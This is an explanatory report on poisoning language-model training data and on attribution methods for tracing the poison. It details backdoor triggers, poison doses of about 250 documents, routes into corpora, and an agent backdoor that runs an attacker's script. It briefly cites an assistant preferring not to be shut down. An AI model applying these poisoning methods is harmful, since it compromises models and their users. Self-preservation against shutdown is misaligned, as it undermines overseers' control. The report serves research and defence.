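# Data poisoning and training-data attribution for language models that generate text

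## What poisoning and attribution mean for a model that writes text

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Training-data attribution means scoring each training example by its estimated effect on a chosen model output. Attribution reverses the poisoner's task, because an investigator starts with a behaviour, such as a false statement or a piece of insecure code from a chatbot, and looks for the data behind it.

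### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of parameters.

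Training text serves as its own answer key. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss measures how poor that prediction was. For a sequence of $T$ tokens the loss is the average negative log-probability:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so less probable tokens add more. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this sum by $T$ for training documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the division because its approximation of the loss's curvature requires the plain sum. The choice affects how much weight a long document gets relative to a short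 one in a ranking.

The gradient of the loss describes how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as each parameter changes. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest kind of training, each step computes the gradient on a few examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The finished model contains no record of which documents changed which parameters. Attribution tries to reconstruct that record. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and some attribution methods need several of them.

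*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards institute NIST, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model using less data of higher quality. Developers commonly begin fine-tuning with example answers written by people. They then collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning.

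Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original parameters fixed. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library of attribution methods, computes gradients for the added matrices alone, which cuts the storage per example by orders of magnitude. This kind of trace covers only the fine-tuning data, so if the fault comes from pretraining, it will rank examples that didn't cause it.

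### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained some models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, others to switch from English to German, and others to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the gibberish attack in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

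*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, in which the attacker's data change the model's parameters, and an activation phase, in which someone gives the trained model the trigger. Until then the model behaves normally, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor. Some recent attacks don't use a fixed phrase as the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) mentions a form of poisoning in which the behaviour appears whenever the conversation fits a certain scenario, so defenders have no unusual string to search for.

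Two other attacks can produce the same symptoms without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot's input often combines the developer's instructions with text from less trusted sources. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text. The other attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents in a database and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An attacker who plants a document in the database can steer the answers. Sources classify this second attack differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses it under poisoning and backdoors, while noting that it works "in a training-free manner", whereas Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection.

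The second classification is more useful for tracing a suspect output, because the training set would be the wrong place to search. A simple first check is to run the same prompt several times without the retrieved text. If the behaviour disappears, its immediate cause was in the input. Attribution is also of little use against an attacker who edits the parameters directly, because no training example caused the behaviour.

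### Attribution as a counterfactual question

Most work on attribution takes its question from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which asks how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". For a text generator, the question is what the model would have written if a given example had not been in its training data.

To answer it, an investigator first expresses the output as a number, the query. In one case that Grosse and colleagues studied, an AI assistant heard that it was about to be shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. Their query was the log-probability of that reply given the prompt. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the query when the model is retrained without one training example. Writing $f$ for the query, $S$ for the training set and $\theta(S)$ for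 the parameters that training on $S$ produces, the effect of example $z$ is

$$f(\theta(S \setminus \{z\})) - f(\theta(S))$$

Suppose the reply has a log-probability of −40 with the document in the training set and −43 without it. The effect of removing the document is −3, which makes the reply about twenty times less likely, so the document supported it. Published scores often have the opposite sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that gives every training example a number for its importance to the query.

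Searching the training data for text similar to an output doesn't establish which text influenced it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the aim of attribution as "causal influence rather than lexical similarity". A page can repeat a suspect answer word for word and have had no effect on it, if the model had already learned the same thing elsewhere. Text that shares few words with an answer can also influence it. For the shutdown reply, the sequence with the highest estimated influence on the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to its computer, Hal, and it shares few words with the reply. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top sequences merely contained words such as "continue" and "existing", in passages about church history and coalition politics.

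The counterfactual can be misleading when the data contain near copies. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one copy probably changes nothing, even though the copies together are influential. Poisoners typically plant many similar documents, so a document may be poisoned even if its leave-one-out effect is near zero.

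On a small model, one can measure a training example's effect by removing it and retraining. Koh and Liang did this for each of 500 images of handwritten digits, using a simple classifier, and found that their estimates of the effects closely matched the measurements. Language models are trained on too many documents to do this for each one. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained saw 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, one retraining per document would mean 260 million pretraining runs. Even those runs would not reliably show each document's effect, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, and that difference could easily be larger than the effect of a single document.

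The effect of a group of examples is even harder to measure. Quirke and colleagues explain that the exact solution is, in principle, the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the other data. That takes $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples, or more than a billion runs for thirty examples. Practical methods instead estimate leave-one-out effects, mostly from gradients, and assume additivity, meaning that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing each example separately.

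### What changes when the model writes text

Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. An investigator studying a classifier can easily choose a query, such as the loss on one test image and its label. A generated answer has no label, so the investigator has to decide whether to explain the whole answer, one sentence or a single wrong name, and the choice can change which training documents rank highest.

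The answer is also a sequence of predicted tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and most of those terms concern grammar and style. When a chatbot names the wrong capital of a country, one or two tokens are wrong. A document that ranks high for the full sentence may have influenced the phrasing but not the error.

Because outputs are sampled, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and the suspect text may have been an unlucky draw. An attribution score for that text concerns its probability under the model, but determining whether a set of documents made bad answers more frequent requires looking at many answers. One approach, which Quirke and colleagues support in their library, is to generate several answers, have a second model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and attribute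 the graded group as a whole.

Training also differs for text. A labelled image supplies one target, whereas a 512-token document supplies about 512, and only a handful of them may contain the evidence for a given fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one example, the usual loss gave little weight to the tokens that carried the fact, and a document that had taught the answer ranked 582nd out of 1,000. Averaging over a whole document dilutes such evidence, and a poisoned document can be mostly ordinary text.

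### From robust statistics to large models

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few observations can change an estimate. Frank Hampel described them in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed them around 1980. An influence function gives a first-order estimate of how the loss on the query changes when one training example's weight changes slightly, so there is no need to retrain the model. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to deep learning in 2017. Three years later Garima and colleagues proposed TracIn, a simpler method that follows the gradients through training. A training step on one example slightly changes the loss on the query, and the dot product of the two gradients predicts by how much. TracIn adds up these predictions over saved checkpoints. Unlike influence functions, it doesn't require inverting the Hessian, the matrix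 of second derivatives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using gradients from only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. Before 2023, the largest models analyzed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues then applied them to language models with up to 52 billion. They computed influence only for pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the shutdown reply was fine-tuned. They could also search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed sequences with more influence than those they reported.

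### Why the two subjects belong together

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary output, because the retraining that would reveal it takes too much compute. An experimenter who plants poisoned examples, however, knows which data caused the planted behaviour. They can train the model, elicit that behaviour and check where an attribution method ranks the planted examples. Garima and colleagues ran a simple version of this test with image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. On one standard image set, the first fifth of the ranking from their method, TracIn, contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, against less than half for the two rival methods.

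*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, runs a similar test with corrupted facts. One training example places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. The test removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrains the model, and counts how often the false answer still appears. Attribution methods reduced the count more than the baselines did. Retraining checks that the flagged examples caused the false answer, while a ranking alone might only show that they resemble it.

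Planted data are still a special case. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on typical outputs is spread over many training sequences, while an experimenter's poison is a small set of examples with a single purpose. A good score on poison is therefore stronger evidence that a method can find poison than that it can explain an everyday answer.

Attribution is also a possible defence against poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and attribution narrows the search by starting from the misbehaviour. Quirke and colleagues describe researchers who traced a fine-tuned model's harmful answers to the training examples behind them and filtered those out. This reduced the harmful behaviour as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with a leading classifier of harmful content. The defence requires access to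 the training data and an example of the misbehaviour, which a backdoored model doesn't produce until somebody uses the trigger. Attackers can use attribution methods too. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find changes to training images that were too slight for a person to see but flipped a model's predictions on test images.

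## How poison enters a language model and how little is needed

Developers train language models largely on text that other people wrote, and many also build on datasets and models that others have published. An attacker who can write to one of these sources can try to poison the model. The poison then has to get past the developer's filters and, if it entered during pretraining, survive later fine-tuning.

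### Routes into the training data

Anyone can post on the web, but most posts never reach a training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment on a web page will reach one. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much pretraining text, and multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that a comment survives conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters of Dolma 3, an open corpus.

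$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try to poison about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They simulated the comments on archived pages and posted nothing on live sites. Some sites may block automated comments, so the first factor could be too high. The filters removed about 95% of the poisoned pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison, since only 7.2% passed with their original comments. Poisoning through online ads failed because their text doesn't appear in the extracted pages.

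Wikipedia is a smaller target, but developers value it highly. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the English edition in time for the changes to appear in the periodic copies that developers download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that such an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training corpus for OLMo, a family of open language models.

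Some third-party datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and control what later users download from those domains. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers the supply chain for AI agents, models that act through tools and commands. The attacks it covers include poisoned fine-tuning data, base models that already contain a backdoor, and poisoned environments in which developers record an agent's actions as training data. A bad output is especially hard to trace when the developer started from a ready-made base model, because another company may hold the data that caused it.

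Instruction datasets, which contain the example answers used for fine-tuning, are much smaller than pretraining corpora. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English, so the dialect acted as the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the data, or about 40 examples, markedly raised the toxicity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little.

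A dishonest annotator can poison preference data just by reversing some judgements. Abbas and colleagues describe RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which reversed judgements taught a model to write unusually long answers after a trigger word. Screening offers only partial protection at these later stages. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

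### What attackers try to plant

Before 2024, researchers had mostly poisoned language models during fine-tuning, because pretraining cost too much to repeat. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They called an attack persistent if, after this fine-tuning, the poisoned model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

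Three of their four attacks used a trigger. In the first, the trigger made the model answer with gibberish, and this behavior persisted so well that some models produced gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt. The effect was clear even when only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was poisoned. The second attack made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions, and this behavior also persisted. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it failed. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent rise in harmful ones.

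The fourth attack planted false beliefs and preferences, such as the belief that California is larger than Texas. It needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, including when the question was worded in ways that did not appear in the poisoned data. A false belief is easier to investigate than a backdoor because an ordinary question is enough to reproduce it.

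Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded much more. They tested, for example, whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring Boeing over Airbus than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the share of comparisons in which the model favoured the planted preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the gap between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one was only 2.6 percentage points. The two studies used different poison and different fine-tuning data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

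Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. The gibberish attack is the nearest studied case, but it is much narrower. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. Their experiment shows that poison can ruin answers to prompts that contain the trigger, but it does not establish whether a small amount can lower a model's overall quality.

### About 250 documents at every size

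Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a larger percentage of poison always meant more poisoned documents, and they couldn't tell which of the two mattered. Souly and colleagues separated them in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

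The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, and it is high for random-looking text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average. This increase measures how much the text deteriorates on average, not the share of prompts on which the attack works.

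With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. As a share of the largest corpus, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, with 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The poison was thus more than twenty times as dilute in the largest corpus and worked about as well.

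In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether this held for another behaviour. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. The model processes one batch of examples in each training step. The researchers varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much each one held. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share of poison.

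The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch held more of them, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poison. The amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered. About four batches of pure poison were enough when the attack began at any of three different points in Pythia's pretraining. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is roughly 4,000 examples, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The number needed depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread out.

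Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. At all three dataset sizes they tried, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

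$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving for $\beta$ shows that when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so this one is best read as a summary of the trend. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. When they cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

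Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors, although Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that certain clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly as ordinary pretraining continued. In Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning brought the success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. However, this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do. Souly and colleagues did not put the models from their main experiment, including the 13-billion-parameter model, through realistic post-training.

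### Backdoors that survive training as an agent

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours, such as harmful actions by agents, would need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned only this stage. They then used clean training, with example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer.

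The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One of the two triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in a user's ordinary request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. For each of about 1,000 prompts, Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the command. They also reported the share of all responses that contained it. The table gives both measures, averaged over three training runs, for their more effective poison at 0.1% of the data and after all the clean training.

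| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary path: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Ordinary path: single responses | Rare string: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Rare string: single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure therefore means that the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of prompts. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs to succeed only once. For a user who makes a single request containing the trigger, the risk was about 51%. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only by chance. For the middle model with the ordinary trigger, the share of successful prompts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

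Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, because the model had by then learned the conversation format of an agent. An investigator comparing checkpoints might therefore blame the fine-tuning data, although the poison was in the pretraining corpus.

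Poison had a small effect at very low doses. In one training run with the rare string, where poison made up 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest model still produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of individual responses. A run with twenty times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8% of prompts, a reversal that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. In their five runs with 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training.

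### Count or percentage

An attacker has to add more poison as the corpus grows if success depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, extra clean data gives no protection. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the scale of a leading model, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. One person could write the 250 documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, which would make up about 0.000004% of the same corpus.

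A document is a poor unit of dose, which is partly why the failure of 250 documents in the agent experiments doesn't refute the earlier result. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. So 2,500 of the shorter documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor. Yet the gibberish attack succeeded in every model, while the agent attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. The agent backdoor was harder to learn and had to survive three stages of clean training. Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments needs the same caution, because they took 250 pages as the attacker's target but their test comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

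Some of Hu and colleagues' results fit neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage of poisoned documents. The researchers put 50,000 poisoned documents into corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, for the small, middle and large model. With the rare string, the share of successful prompts after all training was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If the count determined success and model size made no difference, the three results should be similar. If the percentage determined success, the effect should be strongest in the smallest corpus. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain much of the pattern, and the results don't show which measure matters for agents.

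Souly and colleagues found that a bigger corpus did not dilute a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, and nothing in their data suggests that this changes just beyond that range. Developers of frontier models therefore cannot assume that a large corpus protects them. But the result does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model, because leading models train on far more text, and their developers filter it and follow pretraining with long post-training.

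The agent experiment partly answers that objection because the backdoor survived a realistic sequence of clean training almost intact. However, its strong results required about half a million documents. Larger models in the experiment were also more vulnerable when the corpus and the poison stayed the same. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as severe at production scale, but extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to a frontier model is very uncertain. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend for planted preferences, with fine-tuning removing more of the effect in larger models. A developer would be unwise to rely on either trend, and can reasonably treat a few hundred documents as a possible threat for simple behaviours.

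### Public campaigns in 2026

Organised groups began trying to poison web data openly in 2026. In January, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to feed corrupted data to AI companies' web crawlers to make their models malfunction. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the corrupted data, and took inspiration from research on how little poison an attack needs. That research mostly concerns planting specific behaviours, whereas Poison Fountain aims to degrade models generally. When the project launched, nobody outside the AI companies knew whether they would train on its data or filter it out.

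A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). By then, misinformation groups had got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Similarly, in February Google's AI Overviews were still describing an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese, according to Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026). AI search summaries rely on retrieved pages, so neither case is evidence that a false post entered a model's training data. A post can change such a summary within hours and stop affecting it once the page disappears.

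## Choosing what to trace and how to check the answer

After ruling out the prompt and any retrieved pages as the source of a suspect output, an investigator can turn to the training data. They first have to choose the query, which is the number that represents the output. They also need a way to check the resulting ranking of training examples, because even a method that works no better than chance produces a ranking.

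### Choosing the query

The most obvious query is the log-probability of the whole passage given the prompt. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* traces generated text with a version of it, the average loss per token. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) count only the tokens the model wrote, not the prompt. This query suits an output that is odd throughout, such as a paragraph copied from a book or an answer in the wrong language. It is a poor choice when only one name is wrong, because most of the score comes from the rest of the sentence.

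The investigator can instead count only the tokens of the name, while the model still reads the earlier words as context. If a chatbot answers that caciocavallo comes from Canada, the query is the log-probability of "Canada" alone. But a list of the countries that other cheeses come from may also score highly, because it makes any country's name more likely at that point in the sentence.

A contrast between two completions reduces this problem. The query becomes

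$$\log p(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{corrected answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

A document that raises the probability of "Canada" and "Italy" equally now has no net effect. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, explain why this matters more for text generation than for classification. In a two-label classifier, lowering the probability of one label raises the other, but a text generator has many possible answers, so making the wrong one less likely doesn't ensure that the right one replaces it.

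They tested the idea on BART, an early summarisation model, after changing place names in some of its training summaries. In one test, they changed London to Belfast in 0.6% of the summaries. They traced five of the resulting errors and measured each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if every planted example ranks above all the others, and about 0.006, the planted share of the data, if the ranking is random. Their full method scored 0.96. It scored 0.86 without a classifier trained on the two ends of the ranking, and 0.18 without the classifier or the contrast. Adding both to TracIn raised its score from 0.02 to 0.87, so the query mattered at least as much as the method.

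The corrected answer should differ from the wrong one only in the error. Otherwise, the ranking will partly reflect differences in length and tone. Contrasting the two answers does not always help. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tried contrasting misaligned answers with corrected versions to find poisoned rows, but selected a plain influence method based on its development data.

A single generated passage is a poor query for tracing a tendency, such as frequent rudeness, because much of its wording is incidental. Quirke and colleagues' library can average the gradients of many passages, which gives more weight to what they have in common. The average is misleading if the passages went wrong for different reasons.

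An experiment in *DATE-LM* suggests that using the model's own words as the query can fail. The benchmark hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and measures how well each method finds them. The standard query is a set of held-out examples from the same unsafe datasets. With that query, the gradient method LESS scored 0.724 on one of the datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model, again measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. When the query was instead the trained model's own unsafe responses, the score fell to 0.006. Only 66 of that dataset's 10,066 examples were unsafe, so a random ranking would score about 0.007. Investigators usually have the model's responses but no sample of the poison, so the higher score is optimistic for them.

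Some behaviours, such as being manipulative, have no fixed wording, and nobody can write down the ideal answer to contrast them with. For these, the query can be a group of answers to one prompt that a second model, the judge, has graded. Quirke and colleagues' library applies to the group the loss from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with the others in its group. In simplified form, for answers $y_i$ with grades $r_i$ and average grade $\bar r$, the query is

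$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\log p(y_i\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose four answers get grades of 9, 7, 2 and 2. Subtracting the average of 5 gives them weights of 4, 2, −3 and −3. Training examples score highly if they make the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. This method contrasts good and bad answers without needing a hand-written correction. However, any bias in the judge affects the ranking. If the judge gives longer answers higher grades, the ranking will partly reflect which examples make answers longer. The method also fails when all the answers get the same grade, because every weight is then zero. A reliable backdoor could cause this on a triggered prompt, and a plain log-probability would then be the better query. Some newer methods query an internal concept in the model instead of text.

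### Fact tracing and behaviour tracing

Fact tracing looks for the documents that state a claim, while behaviour tracing looks for those that caused the model to make it. Chang and colleagues call these "attribution" and "influence" respectively, but most of the literature uses "attribution" for behaviour tracing. A poisoning investigation needs behaviour tracing, but many published tests measure fact tracing because its answers are easier to verify.

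Chang and colleagues compared the two on a model with 8 billion parameters and 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college lies. For each fact, several methods ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. BM25, a standard search algorithm based on shared words, put a sentence stating the fact among its top ten for 77% of the facts, while TrackStar, their gradient method, did so for 50%. The researchers then trained the model for one extra step on each top-ranked sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's sentences raised it by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact and 0.41 for BM25's sentences.

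A passage can make the model more likely to give a fact without stating that fact. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the passage that TrackStar ranked first was about a professor in California who is also called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities when it doesn't know the person. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. A document that lacks the suspect claim may therefore still have influenced the answer, but a high rank isn't enough to show that it did.

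They also traced 1,592 answers that their test had marked as wrong. For 28.5% of these, the retrieved passages included one that supported the model's answer, and many of the answers were correct. For example, the test's listed answer for Ricky Gervais's profession was "comedian", and the model had said "actor". Such cases are a reason to check that a suspect statement is false before looking for whoever planted it.

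### The linear datamodeling score

The most common check of behaviour tracing is whether the scores predict what happens when the training data change. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. For one query, the procedure is:

1. Give every training example a score with the attribution method.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for example half of it.
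3. Train a new model on each subset and measure the query on it.
4. Predict each model's result by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured results.

The method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the average over many queries. Suppose an investigator retrains four models and measures the log-probability of a suspect passage under each.

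| Retrained model | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −44 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 2 | −41 | 3 |
| C | 1.4 | 3 | −42 | 2 |
| D | 2.0 | 4 | −39 | 4 |

The method has the order of B and C wrong. With $d$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $m$ as the number of models, the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+1+1+0)}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

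Four models are far too few in practice. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500, which limits the LDS to small models or to fine-tuning. The LDS also ignores the size of the predicted effects, because it uses only their ranks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale two older methods' predictions to plot them beside the true losses, because the predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

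Chance in training also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared how much a query varies between retrainings on the same subset with how much its average varies between subsets. Call the ratio of these two variances $\lambda$, and let $R$ be the number of retrainings that the tester averages for each subset. For the ordinary correlation, and approximately for ranks,

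$$\text{measured score}=\frac{\text{noise-free score}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

They found a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2, an early text generator. With one retraining per subset, even a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five, these maximum scores rise to about 0.77 and 0.96, so published scores are hard to compare if the tests used different numbers of retrainings. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a separate bias that comes from using too few subsets, after which 32 subsets gave the image classifier's score as accurately as 96 had before.

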